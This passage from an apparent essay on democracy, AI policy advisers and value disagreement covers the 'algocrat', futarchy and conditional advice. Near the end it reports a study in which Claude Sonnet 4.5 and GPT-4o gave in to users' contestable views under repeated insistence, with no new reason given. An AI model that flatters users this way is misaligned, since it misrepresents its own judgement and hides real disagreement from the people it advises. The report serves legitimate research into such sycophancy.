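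In the debate about AI companions, by contrast, evaluations made up 33.4 per cent of all the clashes. Andrew Huberman, a neuroscientist, didn't dispute the evidence from Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a companion chatbot company, that such systems reduce loneliness, but he doubted that comfort from an artificial partner was the same good as comfort from a human one. Evaluations clashed more often than their share of the premises would predict, but the debate had only 65 optimistic and pessimistic conclusions, so Koçak and colleagues could not rule out chance.

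### How far to trust the podcast result

To check the method, two doctoral students extracted arguments from 30 of the summaries, then reviewed the 200 arguments that the models had extracted from the same summaries. Both accepted 196 without reservation, and neither found anything invented. This suggests that the models extracted arguments reliably, but the students did not check how the models labelled the disagreements or identified the roots, and the figures of 11.1 and 6.7 per cent depend on both steps.

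The method is also poorly suited to finding disguised value disagreement. Suppose a guest dislikes automation because they believe work gives people dignity, but argues only that AI will destroy jobs faster than the economy can create them. This argument doesn't need a premise about dignity, so nothing in it would lead the models to add one. Their output would include the guest's forecast but not the value that motivated it.

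Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that what people say may differ from the reasoning that led them to an opinion. But they point to a separate project in which experts with opposing views on AI risk spent months working through their disagreements. There was a good chance that any hidden values would emerge in that time, yet the project also traced the dispute mainly to forecasts and causal beliefs. Hidden values are therefore unlikely to explain most of the disagreement among experts about AI risk.

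Citizens who reject a policy may disagree with its supporters about priorities rather than about what the policy would do. There is far more room for such disagreement over a tax reform, which helps some people at the expense of others, than over human extinction, which nearly everyone thinks would be terrible.

Many of the guests' conclusions were also forecasts. People who disagree about whether AI will cause mass unemployment naturally disagree about facts and causes, whereas a claim that the government should act also requires an objective. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but Altman concluded that the transition isn't a cause for concern, while Dalio concluded that it calls for an emergency plan. Two of the four roots of their disagreement were evaluative, a much larger share than in the jobs debate as a whole.

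There was also no AI system advising the guests. A citizen who hears that an AI recommends a tax reform may distrust the system or object to its role, and neither reaction would appear in a debate about whether AI is dangerous.

### Why the answers differ

Whether people's policy views follow their estimates or their values seems to depend mostly on the issue. In the same survey, public-finance economists' views on school funding followed their estimates, while their views on welfare benefits followed their values. Nearly everyone wants higher test scores, but people disagree about how much the state should redistribute. This suggests that an AI system's recommendation of a tax reform would meet more value disagreement than its recommendation of a way to teach reading.

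The comparison between the two groups of economists supports this. Values and policy opinions had a typical correlation of 0.53 among labour economists and 0.35 among public-finance economists. On the two proposals that both groups rated, however, the correlation was lower among labour economists (0.43) than among public-finance economists (0.57). Fuchs and colleagues concluded that the overall difference came from the questions, not from labour economists being more ideological.

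How much people have already thought about a question probably matters. A specialist has usually worked out an estimate before a researcher asks for one, while many citizens have never thought about how an estate tax affects saving. A citizen's answer may be a guess that plays no part in their position on the tax. Such a guess will predict that position poorly, even if the citizen would care about good evidence. None of these studies used the same questions for experts and the public, so they can't show how large this effect is.

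The result also depends on how close each question comes to the policy itself. Asking whether the government should redistribute more makes values seem to predict recommendations strongly, because the question is already partly about policy. A narrower question, such as how much more a pound is worth to a poor person than to a rich one, would probably predict less. Forecasts can overlap with recommendations in the same way. Some experts in the study by Drupp and colleagues think the discount rate should equal the interest rate, so their interest rate forecast is also their recommendation. This partly explains why the two were so closely linked.

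### Which came first

Even perfect questions would not show why people's values and forecasts go together. As with the surveys of moral and factual beliefs, either could have shaped the other, or people could have taken both from their political party.

Researchers can't settle this by controlling for values in a statistical model. Suppose people's beliefs about cost determine how much redistribution they want, which determines how they vote. If a researcher compares only people who want the same amount of redistribution, beliefs about cost will seem to make no difference to their votes, even though changing those beliefs would change the votes.

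This doesn't help Friedman's case on the minimum wage, because estimates of job losses accounted for only 3 per cent of the variation even when Fuchs and colleagues left values out. But the opposite mistake is possible on school funding, which seemed to be Friedman's best case. The link between values and support for funding fell by almost half once they took the test-score estimates into account. Some economists may have wanted state funding for reasons of fairness, and therefore come to expect better scores. Their value disagreement would then look like a disagreement about test scores, even if they were asked about the two separately.

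An experiment that changes either beliefs or priorities and measures the effect on the other is more informative. The capital punishment experiment described earlier changed people's moral views, and their factual beliefs shifted to match. Stantcheva's video on costs changed people's forecasts but not their support for the taxes. The survey of labour economists also contained a small experiment of this kind. Half of them gave their estimates before their policy opinions, and half gave them after. Those who gave estimates first were less favourable to higher welfare benefits, though the order made no significant difference to average views on the other five proposals.

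Fuchs and colleagues also suggested that future surveys ask economists what new findings would change their minds. An economist who opposes a higher minimum wage might name a switching value, saying they would support the increase if it eliminated fewer than 1 per cent of teenage jobs. If good evidence later indicated a loss of half a per cent, researchers could check whether the economist now supported the increase.

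## What the diagnosis means for the justification of democracy

People often defend democracy on the grounds that it governs well. That defence weakens if AI systems come to choose policies with better results than elected governments achieve. If much of the resistance to AI advice is value disagreement, however, people may be disputing what counts as a better result. That suggests an argument for keeping democracy:

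1. Many people would keep democratic government even if an AI produced better outcomes.
2. Some of them would do so because they don't accept the AI's standard of "better".
3. A more accurate forecast cannot show which standard is right.
4. People reasonably disagree about the standard.
5. When people reasonably disagree about the standard, they should choose it by vote.
6. So an AI's better forecasts do not remove the case for democracy.

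Premises 1 and 2 describe attitudes, so surveys and experiments can test them. Premise 3 holds because probabilities alone can't rank policies unless one policy dominates the others. Premise 5 is a moral claim and the hardest to defend. The conclusion needs only premises 3, 4 and 5. Premises 1 and 2 help explain why people are loyal to democracy, but people can be loyal to a bad institution, or loyal to a good one for bad reasons.

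Premise 1 isn't true of everyone. Lechterman cites a 2021 survey in which 51 per cent of Europeans, 40 per cent of Americans and 31 per cent of Britons supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. In China the figure was over 75 per cent.

### Three explanations of loyalty to democracy

Suppose a government proposes to let an AI system set all taxes and spending for ten years, and predicts that the country will be better off. One citizen might refuse because they value democracy in itself and want to keep it even if the country would be somewhat worse off in other ways. Another might not believe the prediction. A third might believe every figure in the prediction and still deny that the country would be better off.

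A researcher could distinguish value disagreement from empirical doubt by testing two changes to the offer: confirming the forecast to the citizen's satisfaction, or leaving it unconfirmed and giving the AI the citizen's own objective.

| Why the citizen keeps democracy | Forecast confirmed | AI adopts the citizen's objective |
|---|---|---|
| Values democracy in itself | Still refuses | Still refuses |
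| Doubts the forecast | Accepts | Still refuses |
| Rejects the AI's standard of "better" | Still refuses | Accepts |

Changing the objective doesn't persuade the doubter, who still expects the AI to fail. Someone who both doubts the forecast and rejects the standard would accept only after both changes, so the researcher would also need to test the two changes together.

The last row is awkward for defenders of democracy, because someone who would hand power to an AI with the right priorities doesn't value democracy for its own sake. Nadia might accept an AI ruler that gave average income a weight of 0.8, and Tom might accept one that gave it 0.4, but a country can have only one of them. They may both support elections only because each is afraid of getting the other's ruler.

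The first row can also include people whose reason is value disagreement. Suppose Nadia would reject even an AI with her own weights, because she thinks it unfair to impose them on Tom. The researcher could identify this reason by asking her about a country where everyone shared her weights. If she would accept the AI there, her objection depends on people disagreeing.

### The algocrat

Lechterman imagines an AI ruler, the "algocrat", that has analysed everything anyone has digitised. It knows what citizens prefer but doesn't have to do what they want. It uses "its own judgments about justice and the common good" to decide which preferences deserve to count and how to resolve conflicts between them.

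Instrumentalists think democracy is justified because it tends to produce better results than other systems. Lechterman lists these results: respect for human rights, peaceful resolution of conflicts, prosperity, moderate inequality and the satisfaction of people's preferences. Lechterman argues that if engineers could overcome problems such as bias and hacking, a consistent instrumentalist would be morally obliged to hand political decisions to the algocrat.

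This claim relies on an agreed standard of good results. Most people want everything on the list, but they disagree about how much prosperity to give up for more equality. Even if the algocrat did better on every item, and the list left out nothing that anyone cared about, this disagreement would still matter if there were a third option.

Suppose a parliament could use the same AI's forecasts and set its own priorities. The table compares this parliament with today's parliament and the algocrat, using Nadia's and Tom's weights.

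| Who decides | Average income | Income of the poorest fifth | Nadia's score | Tom's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's parliament | +1% | +1% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The algocrat | +3% | +2% | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| A parliament with the AI's forecasts | +2% | +4% | 2.4 | 3.2 |

Tom and Nadia both prefer the algocrat to today's parliament. If the better-informed parliament is also available, Tom prefers it, while Nadia still prefers the algocrat. Both are consistent instrumentalists with reason to want the government to use the AI's forecasts, but only Nadia has reason to let the AI rule.

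Lechterman could reply that the algocrat's results are better by the correct standard, whatever that is. The obligation would then hold, but nobody could use it to persuade Tom without first convincing him that his standard was wrong.

People who defend democracy by its results have a similar problem. In *Disagreement and epistemic arguments for democracy*, Ingham (2013) asks whether they can show that democracy tends to produce reasonable outcomes without assuming a controversial view of what those outcomes should be.

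### From disagreement to voting

Disagreement alone doesn't show that people should vote. Valentini (2010), in *Justice and Democracy*, describes friends in a hurry who each reach a different figure when splitting a long restaurant bill. One of them has a doctorate in mathematics, so it makes sense to accept his answer. Valentini thinks higher stakes would only strengthen the case for deferring to an expert. The others needn't feel insulted, just as it isn't an insult when an engineer knows better whether a building is sound.

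Valentini calls this kind of disagreement thin, because the friends agree about what would make an answer correct. If disagreement about justice were thin, democracy might still be useful, for example to stop rulers abusing their power, but justice itself would not require it.

Disagreement about a policy is deep when people also disagree about what would make a policy right. Some people think a policy is right if God commands it, others if it produces the most wellbeing, and others if it follows principles that people would choose under ideal conditions. So they also disagree about who the experts are. Valentini argues that when disagreement is both deep and reasonable, equal respect for citizens requires democracy.

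Nadia and Tom's disagreement could be thin or deep. It is thin if they both think the right weight is the one that produces the most life satisfaction. They would then be disagreeing about a forecast that nobody had given them, and an AI with good enough data could settle the matter. The disagreement is deep if Tom thinks the poorest households have a claim to help however satisfied they are, and Nadia doesn't, because data on satisfaction won't settle that. So premise 5 is plausible only if premise 4 means deep disagreement.

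Valentini assumes that justice demands equal respect, and doesn't try to persuade anyone who denies it. Valentini also sets aside unreasonable views, such as support for slavery. Winning a vote doesn't make a view correct. In 2009 Swiss voters approved a ban on building minarets, a ban that Valentini says strikes most people as unjust. At most, a vote like that gives the losers a reason to accept the decision.

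Even deep disagreement supports giving people an equal say more directly than it supports voting. An AI could ask every citizen for a weight and use the average. Suppose 55 per cent of citizens give average income a weight of 0.65 and the other 45 per cent give it 0.2. Policy A ranks above policy B for anyone whose weight is above 0.6, so A would win a vote. But the average weight is about 0.45, so the AI would choose B. Both methods count everyone equally. Averaging rewards people who exaggerate their weights, and this is a good practical reason to prefer voting, but the reason doesn't follow from the disagreement.

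### What the gap in justification leaves open

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines the related question of who should choose the values that AI systems follow. If we were certain which values were correct, we would be justified in building them in, but reasonable disagreement makes us uncertain. Steingrüber and Baum call this missing justification a "justificatory gap", which democrats hope to fill by giving everyone affected a say.

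The gap doesn't show that democracy can fill it. Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising argument is that democracy prevents illegitimate coercion. To make this argument, democrats have to show that:

- an AI's built-in values can coerce its users
- such coercion would be unjustified
- a democratic decision could justify it
- leaving the choice to experts could not prevent illegitimate coercion.

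All four claims face difficulties. For example, an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat doesn't coerce people who can easily use another assistant or buy the meat themselves. Experts could therefore prevent coercion by always letting people choose among AIs with different values. But this doesn't work for an income tax, since a country can't let each citizen choose a tax code. So the argument from coercion is stronger for an AI that sets taxes than for one that does the shopping.

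The third claim has a bootstrapping problem, because a fair vote already depends on values that some people might also reasonably reject, such as the belief that votes should count equally. If a decision instead had to satisfy everyone, people might agree on so little that their agreement would hardly restrain an AI.

Experts might also have their own way to justify a choice under uncertainty. Steingrüber and Baum mention a rule called "maximise expected choiceworthiness", which scores each option under every moral view and weights the scores by how likely each view is to be correct. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Nadia's weights are right and a 40 per cent chance that Tom's are. Using their original scores for the two policies:

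A: 0.6 × 2.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 1.56

B: 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 1.6 = 1.36

The rule selects A without a vote, but it would select B if the expert thought Nadia's weights had less than a 50 per cent chance of being right. Tom could therefore dispute the expert's probabilities just as he disputes Nadia's weights, and the rule doesn't specify whose probabilities to use.

Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts and democratic procedures may each be insufficient on their own. They suggest combining the two, at least for some uses of AI, with safeguards against AI monopolies.

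### An AI that is better at values

The argument for voting so far assumes that the AI's priorities are no better than anyone else's. But if some value judgements are better than others, an AI might also be better at making them. A democrat could reply that no value judgement is better than any other, but would then struggle to claim that ignoring Tom is wrong.

There is already some evidence that AI models contain a lot of moral knowledge. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, used dilemmas for which philosophers had written marking schemes listing the points a good analysis should cover. Three leading models scored about 70 per cent when they wrote ordinary answers. When asked to write marking schemes instead, they captured 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' content. In 100 dilemmas selected to favour the philosophers, 11 models together produced more than twice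 as many unique points as the philosophers did.

A model can mention relevant points, such as average income and the poorest fifth, without deciding how much each should count. Small models also did surprisingly well, and one with 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the test may measure breadth of knowledge better than judgement. Zhu and Lazar think their wider results are also evidence that models can weigh considerations. They found that many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific, and that rewriting them raised the models' scores by about 18 points.

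*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of weighing in the choices of five models, including GPT-5.2. The models had to choose which of two moral violations was worse. If a model rates unfairness as worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty as worse than irreverence, it should also rate unfairness as worse than irreverence. Otherwise no ranking of values can describe its choices.

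Of the 60 sets of choices, only 60 per cent fitted a single ranking, and only 13 per cent did so decisively. Reversing the order in which the violations appeared changed the results in 26 of 30 comparisons. Yet when the researchers averaged each model's choices, four of the five models seemed to have stable and very similar rankings.

Defending democracy by pointing to this inconsistency would be unwise. Wasson and colleagues tested the models without letting them reason first, and people's moral choices can also depend on the order of the options. In the earlier experiment with policy outcomes, models' choices were much more consistent. Future models may well weigh values consistently in both kinds of task, though this wouldn't show that their weights were right.

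Another reply is that a large electorate might judge even better than an AI. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. With 1,001 voters who are each right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right more than 99 per cent of the time, more often than an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time. But voters influence one another, so their judgements are not independent. And if each were right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority would almost always be wrong. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer. Steingrüber and Baum point out that this assumption fits badly with a case for democracy that starts from uncertainty about whether there is one.

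### Knowing who judges well

A better reply is that people have no agreed way to tell who judges values well. Estlund, in *Making truth safe for democracy*, accepts that there are political truths and that some people know them better than others. But their knowledge can justify giving them power only if other people can recognise it, and reasonable citizens will disagree about who has it.

Estlund compares political experts with car mechanics. We can identify a good mechanic because we agree that a car should run smoothly. Some politicians are better at raising taxes and others at lowering them, but a political expert would also have to know which to do. People disagree about that, so they can't agree on whose record is a success.

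The same is true of AI. Forecasting tournaments can show that an AI predicts well, because everyone eventually sees what happened, but no later event will show that average income deserved a weight of 0.8. Examiners could reject any AI that defended slavery or torture, but two AIs could pass every test of this kind and still disagree as much as Nadia and Tom do. Kogelmann (2022), in *Finding the Epistocrats*, similarly argues that there is no way to identify the competent voters to whom some proposals would give more influence.

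An AI might instead convince people by argument. If it persuaded nearly everyone, including people who were strongly opposed at first, that would be some evidence of good judgement, although a skilled manipulator might do the same. But citizens who found its arguments convincing could vote for its proposals without needing to give it power.

Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority has to make up for some failing in the people who obey, such as unreliable judgement, without exposing them to very similar problems. For example, citizens who are bad at judging what is just may also be bad at noticing when an AI has begun to judge badly. This argument doesn't rely on disagreement about who the experts are.

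### Fairness to the losing side

Suppose people did agree that an AI had good judgement. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that producing better policy outcomes would not settle whether it had a right to govern. The answer depends partly on how the people who lose a decision are treated.

*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) argues that a transparent vote gives the losers a reason to accept defeat, because they can see how it produced the result. This reason is weaker for people who are always in the minority. When a language model combines people's views into a verdict, the losers can't inspect how it did so or be sure that nobody tampered with it.

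Wichers, in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, adds that people who lose a democratic decision can keep opposing it and may later reverse it. But voters do not elect the people who choose an AI's objective.

Better design could meet some of these complaints. Engineers might build an AI whose reasoning anyone could check, and a government might review its objective every few years. Voting isn't neutral either, since counting votes and averaging weights can produce different policies. But if Tom loses a vote, he loses to people who had the same say. He has no comparable reason to accept an algocrat's weights if he thinks they are wrong.

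Some philosophers also defend democracy on the grounds that giving some people more power than others treats the rest as inferior. Lechterman doubts that this objection works against the algocrat, which isn't a person and doesn't live among citizens or enjoy social privileges. But Steingrüber and Baum point out that when an AI imposes values on people, the main coercer is whoever chose those values. If a company set the algocrat's objective, citizens would live under that company's priorities, and the objection would apply to the company. The algocrat avoids the objection only if it forms its own judgements.

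### Moral achievement without disagreement

Epistocracy is rule by whoever is more likely to make correct decisions. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to rule by an AI. Donahue still opposes every form of epistocracy, on the grounds that none gives a people adequate opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement. The loss is to the people as a group, not to its individual members.

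Suppose two countries close a cruel prison system. In one, citizens campaign for years and then vote to close it. In the other, an AI ruler closes it without consulting anyone. The prisoners may benefit equally, and individuals in both countries may have behaved admirably, but only in the first country did the people achieve the reform together.

Donahue's argument would hold even if everyone agreed about ends. If everyone in a country had Nadia's weights, the argument from value disagreement would give no reason to vote on them. Someone who objects only to imposing values on others would then accept a trustworthy AI deciding for everyone, as Jacopo decided about the restaurant bill. Donahue would still object, because the people would have no part in what the AI achieved. Letting citizens set the ends while an AI finds the means would meet much of the argument from value disagreement, but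 on Donahue's view it might leave citizens too little to achieve.

Donahue has to explain how much harm is worth accepting for collective achievement. If the AI would have closed the prisons ten years earlier, the prisoners could complain that they suffered for the sake of other people's moral record. Estlund makes a similar point about defending democracy by its good effects on citizens' character, since a system that avoided many atrocities could easily be worth more. He also argues that taking part in politics has these effects only if citizens believe it serves some other purpose. People who knew that an AI would always decide better might find it hard to regard their own decisions as achievements.

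### If the thesis is true of most, some or no resistance

If most resistance to AI policy advice were value disagreement, better forecasts would persuade few people, and governments would be wrong to blame the resistance on ignorance about AI. The resistance also wouldn't be evidence that people value democracy in itself, because many people who resist the advice might accept an AI with their own priorities. Defenders of democracy would still need to convince them that it is unfair to impose those priorities on everyone else.

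If only some resistance to AI policy recommendations were disguised value disagreement, a government would have to look at each policy separately. It could rely more on AI where people shared an objective, as they may when choosing a way to teach reading, and didn't object to how the decision was made. On taxes, it would more often need a fair way to decide how much weight each objective gets. Confirming the forecasts would be worthwhile in both cases, since it would reassure people who doubted them and make it easier to see who objected for another reason.

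If none of the resistance were value disagreement, everyone who resisted would doubt the forecast, distrust the adviser or object to the procedure. Good evidence and independent checks could then win over many of them, and most of those who still resisted would value democracy in itself. Premise 2 would be false, but premises 3, 4 and 5 could still be true. Nadia and Tom could disagree deeply about taxes without ever having resisted an AI's advice, perhaps because no AI had yet recommended a policy that either disliked. Their disagreement would still support giving them both a say, even though neither had disguised it as doubt about a forecast.

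## Procedures that put factual and value questions to different judges

If people should vote on priorities and leave predictions to whoever predicts best, a government needs a way to keep the two apart. Otherwise people who lose an argument about priorities can continue it by disputing the forecast. Several procedures try to prevent this by assigning priorities and predictions to different judges.

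### Bullets in Denver

In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed handgun bullets, which they said too often failed to stop someone from shooting back. The chief recommended a hollow-point bullet that flattens on impact and said it was also less likely to ricochet. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups objected that it was an outlawed "dum-dum" bullet that caused worse injuries. Both sides recruited ballistics experts and argued for or against particular bullets. Dhami and Mumpower (2018) write in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* that policymakers ended up judging ballistics, which they weren't qualified to do, while ballistics experts made policy judgments and did so poorly.

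The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman split the question up. They first asked policymakers what mattered in a bullet, and arrived at three things: stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the threat to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on all three, without saying which was best. Officials and citizens supplied the weights, and a formula combined the two:

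score = w₁ × stopping power + w₂ × avoiding serious injury + w₃ × safety of bystanders

With equal weights, the formula picked a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the standard one and was less likely to injure them seriously or threaten bystanders. The police and the city council accepted the bullet, and the police began using it.

Hammond already had a way to infer from people's judgements how much weight they give to each factor. In a study from the 1950s, ten clinicians judged the intelligence of 78 patients from inkblot tests. Hammond used half the patients to fit a formula for each clinician, with a weight for each of four features of the test. The formulas predicted the clinicians' judgements of the other half with a median correlation of 0.85. If a researcher asks people to rate imaginary bullets and tells them each bullet's effects, the same technique can show what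 they care about without relying on their beliefs about ballistics.

The Denver case was easier than it looks. The new bullet was better than the old one on all three counts, so the weights mattered only for choosing among the other candidates. They would matter much more in judging a tax reform that helps some people at others' expense.

Equal weights are also a value judgement, and their effect depends on how the experts build their scales. Suppose the candidate bullets cause between 20 and 40 units of injury, and the experts score the mildest 0 and the worst 100. Bullets at 25 and 35 units are then 50 points apart. If someone adds a bullet that causes 70 units, the same two are only 20 points apart, so the difference in injury between them counts for much less, although the weight on injury is unchanged. Hammond and Adelman could reply that a councillor who disliked the weights or the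 scales could see them and propose others, whereas in the original dispute nobody could see the priorities behind a preference for one bullet.

### Citizens choose the aims

The philosopher Thomas Christiano would divide the work of a whole democracy in a similar way. Citizens would choose the aims of policy, including the trade-offs between them, by voting for parties that offer different packages. Representatives would bargain over these packages and make laws. Experts and officials would look for the means to achieve the aims.

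Christiano's reason, as quoted in a critic's blog post, *values only voting* (2017), is that knowledge of means requires "an immense amount of social science", which citizens in general could acquire only by abandoning the division of labour. The critic credits Christiano for admitting this, but thinks that badly informed voters produce bad government.

The arrangement also depends on experts pursuing the citizens' aims rather than their own. In a 2012 essay, Christiano relied partly on people with overlapping knowledge to keep experts in check. A politician may understand enough economics to question an economist, and a journalist enough to question the politician. Rival parties also have their own experts, who gain from exposing each other's mistakes. In *Democracy, Public Equality and Modern State*, Christiano (2015) treats this division of labour as part of working out what democratic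 ideals require in a modern state. If an AI system took over the experts' job, the opposition would presumably need its own AI system.

British monetary policy works somewhat like this. The elected government sets an inflation target of 2 per cent, and a committee at the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. But when inflation jumps, the committee must also decide how quickly to bring it down, and doing so faster usually means more job losses. The committee therefore has to choose between jobs and stable prices when it sets rates, and voters have not made that choice for it.

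Christiano could answer that citizens' aims should include such trade-offs, so the government should tell the committee how much unemployment to accept. That would help, but citizens can't sensibly choose a trade-off before they know what each option involves. Like the voter who wanted everyone over 80 to receive care at home, they may revise an aim once they learn what they would have to give up for it. The experts would have to report back before the aims were final, and citizens would need to understand at least some of the findings.

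### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

Robin Hanson, who suspects that people use facts as a cover for values, would also take the choice of means away from officials. Under his proposal, futarchy, elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and later oversee how it is measured, while speculators bet on which policies will raise it. *Futarchy* gives the basic rule that a proposal becomes law when betting market prices clearly indicate that it would increase expected national welfare.

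Each proposal has two markets for an asset that pays according to measured welfare. Trades in the first count only if the government adopts the policy, and trades in the second count only if it doesn't. Once the government decides, the trades that don't count are cancelled and the traders get their money back. Suppose the asset pays £1 for each point on the welfare index. If it trades at £104 in the first market and £101 in the second, traders expect about three more points of welfare with the policy than without it, so the policy becomes law.

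Hanson (2000) argues in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* that democracies fail largely because they don't gather enough of the available information, and that speculative markets gather it better than other institutions. Betting markets beat major national polls in 451 of 596 comparisons for American presidential elections, and beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales six times out of eight. These good results concern single outcomes, whereas futarchy depends on the difference between two conditional prices.

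That difference can mislead. Suppose a rescue package always adds 5 points of welfare, but governments tend to adopt it when the economy is in trouble. Without the package, welfare would be 80 in a bad economy and 100 in a good one. If traders think a bad economy is 80 per cent likely given that the package passes, and 20 per cent likely given that it doesn't, they will expect:

with the package: 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 105 = 89

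without it: 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 100 = 96

The prices make a helpful package look harmful. This can happen whenever the decision depends on something the traders don't yet know. A government could reduce the problem by deciding some proposals at random, though it might struggle to explain this to voters.

Some crypto projects already use a version of futarchy. The LessWrong post *where are all the decision markets* describes a platform, MetaDAO, that runs it for startups and passes a proposal only if markets predict that it will raise the price of the project's token. The post argues that such markets mostly disappoint, because few people know enough about one company's decision to trade on it and because token prices move for unrelated reasons. AI forecasters might ease the shortage of traders by setting reasonable opening prices cheaply.

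Better forecasters would not help a country agree on what to measure. Holders of the same token share an interest in its price, but citizens disagree about what counts as national welfare. Suppose parliament must set the weight on average income in its welfare measure, and everyone has seen the forecasts for policies A and B from the earlier two-policy example. A wins if the weight is above 0.6. Supporters of A will therefore ask for 0.7 and supporters of B for 0.5, and the vote on the measure becomes a vote on the policy. A supporter of A might even return to arguing about facts, by saying that average income is the more accurate guide to how well a country is doing.

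Hanson doesn't claim to remove this disagreement. He suggests that the measure could include happiness, inequality, health, leisure and the environment, and says that futarchy could produce anything from extreme socialism to a minimal state, depending on what voters want. A futarchist can add that the same measure must cover taxes, hospitals and carbon emissions, so it is harder to rig for any one of them. This is a fair reply if the measure's weights stay fixed. If the next parliament could change them before the bets paid out, traders would have to predict that parliament's values, and the price of policy A would partly reflect their guesses about an election. The economist Tyler Cowen has said he would bet against futarchy because values and beliefs can't be separated so easily.

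### Advice with the weights left open

An AI adviser can give conditional advice, reporting which policy ranks highest under which weights, without choosing a measure or naming a single best policy. For policies A and B, it would report the threshold of 0.6 and leave the choice to others.

This becomes more useful with more policies. Suppose the AI also examines policies C and D. Policy C raises average income by 2 per cent and the income of the poorest fifth by 1 per cent. Policy D raises average income by 2.5 per cent but lowers the income of the poorest fifth by 0.5 per cent.

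| Weight on average income | A | B | C | D | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (Tom) | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 | B |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 | C |
| 0.8 (Nadia) | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.9 | A |

B scores highest when the weight is below 0.5, C when it is between 0.5 and about 0.67, and A when it is higher. D never scores highest, although no other policy beats it on both effects, so a parliament that scores policies this way can drop D without agreeing on a weight. The table also shows that C is a possible compromise, scoring 0.4 points below Nadia's favourite with her weight and 0.2 below Tom's with his. A system that reported only its top choice for Nadia or for Tom would have left out C.

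Conditional advice also makes objections easier to diagnose. If Tom says the AI is wrong, the ministry can show him that the AI recommends B for someone with his priorities. He then has no value disagreement with the AI, because its advice doesn't favor any one set of priorities. If he still rejects the advice, he probably doubts the forecast, distrusts the system or objects to its role, unless he cares about something the table leaves out.

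The economist Ottmar Edenhofer and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch proposed a similar role for scientific advisers on environmental policy in 2015. They compared advisers to mapmakers and politicians to navigators. The advisers identify the aims that people disagree about, trace several policy pathways towards them, and describe the costs, risks and side effects of each. The public and its representatives then reconsider their aims, and the advisers revise their analysis if necessary.

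Edenhofer had helped lead the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2014 report on cutting emissions, which contains something like such a map. In models that limited warming to about 2 degrees, doing without carbon capture raised the cost by a median of 138 per cent, while phasing out nuclear power raised it by 7 per cent. An opponent of nuclear power could accept both figures and still decide that avoiding it was worth the extra 7 per cent.

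The obvious worry is that whoever maps the policy pathways decides which ones to include. Governments clearly thought this mattered in 2014, because they removed charts that grouped countries by income from the report's summary. Edenhofer and Kowarsch would involve the people affected and repeat the process, so that critics could ask for a missing pathway. This probably works better for organised groups than for people who don't know the map exists.

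### Several measures instead of one

Conditional advice is only as reliable as the statistics behind it. If the government measures average income carefully and the cost of basic groceries badly, Tom can look up the policy that matches his weights, but he can't check whether the figures for the poorest households are right.

Thoma's complaint that official indicators leave people with unequal evidence applies even when a majority has fairly chosen what to measure. Official measures tend to last, so a past majority's priorities can keep shaping debate after opinion has changed. This is a serious objection to futarchy's single measure, since the people who lost the vote on it would have the least evidence to challenge it with.

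British inflation statistics have moved towards Thoma's remedy of several indicators and adjustable weights. In 2022 the Office for National Statistics announced indices that weight every household equally instead of by its spending, and an index that tracks the cheapest versions of common household items on supermarket websites. The office also lets people estimate their personal inflation rate online. Thoma thinks these changes are at least partly a response to the anti-poverty campaigners.

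Thoma accepts that added complexity limits how many measures a dashboard can hold. A good interface helps, such as the sliders that re-rank countries on the OECD's Better Life Index. Having several measures also lets people pick whichever figure suits them, as when a company uses a low inflation index to hold down wages and a high one to justify its prices. Thoma replies that if everyone can see the same set of indices, others can notice this and object. Sometimes a government still needs to keep to one measure. A health service that switched between two ways of valuing a year of life, for example, would treat similar patients differently for no good reason.

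A more worrying possibility is that each political side will trust only its own numbers. Thoma answers that people could still have the dashboard itself in common, and could accept a figure as correct given certain values without holding those values. They could, but it depends on how they come across the figures. A newspaper that prints only the index its readers like would undo much of the benefit, and Thoma suspects that the media may now be a bigger obstacle than statistical agencies.

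### AI systems that keep disagreement visible

An AI system could present the dashboard or the conditional advice, but language models tend to smooth over disagreement. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, tested this with short conversations in which a user asked for guidance, expressed a contestable view, and then insisted on it more strongly without giving a new reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73 per cent of 198 conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 81 per cent of 100.

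Coders judged that Claude had a principled reason for only 18 per cent of its changes of position, and GPT-4o for 11 per cent. The coders had to count unclear cases as giving in, so the true shares may be higher. Both models kept their positions most often when the facts could be checked, and gave in most often on personal and professional questions that depended on values. These are older models and the study was small. But if a newer adviser behaved the same way, Nadia and Tom could each leave a chat believing the AI shared their priorities. A ministry would do better to publish one table for everyone than to let each citizen get the advice in conversation.

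In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) built a system called the "AI Council" to display disagreement. Three AI agents each argue for one policy option over three rounds. Seven other agents, each told to judge from a perspective such as security, practicality or efficiency, read the debate and rank the options separately. Sela ran 120 of these debates about child welfare and housing.

When one small model filled every role, the seven judges often agreed despite their different instructions. Using a different model for each judge reduced the concentration of their first choices from 71 to 46 per cent for child welfare and from 46 to 23 per cent for housing.

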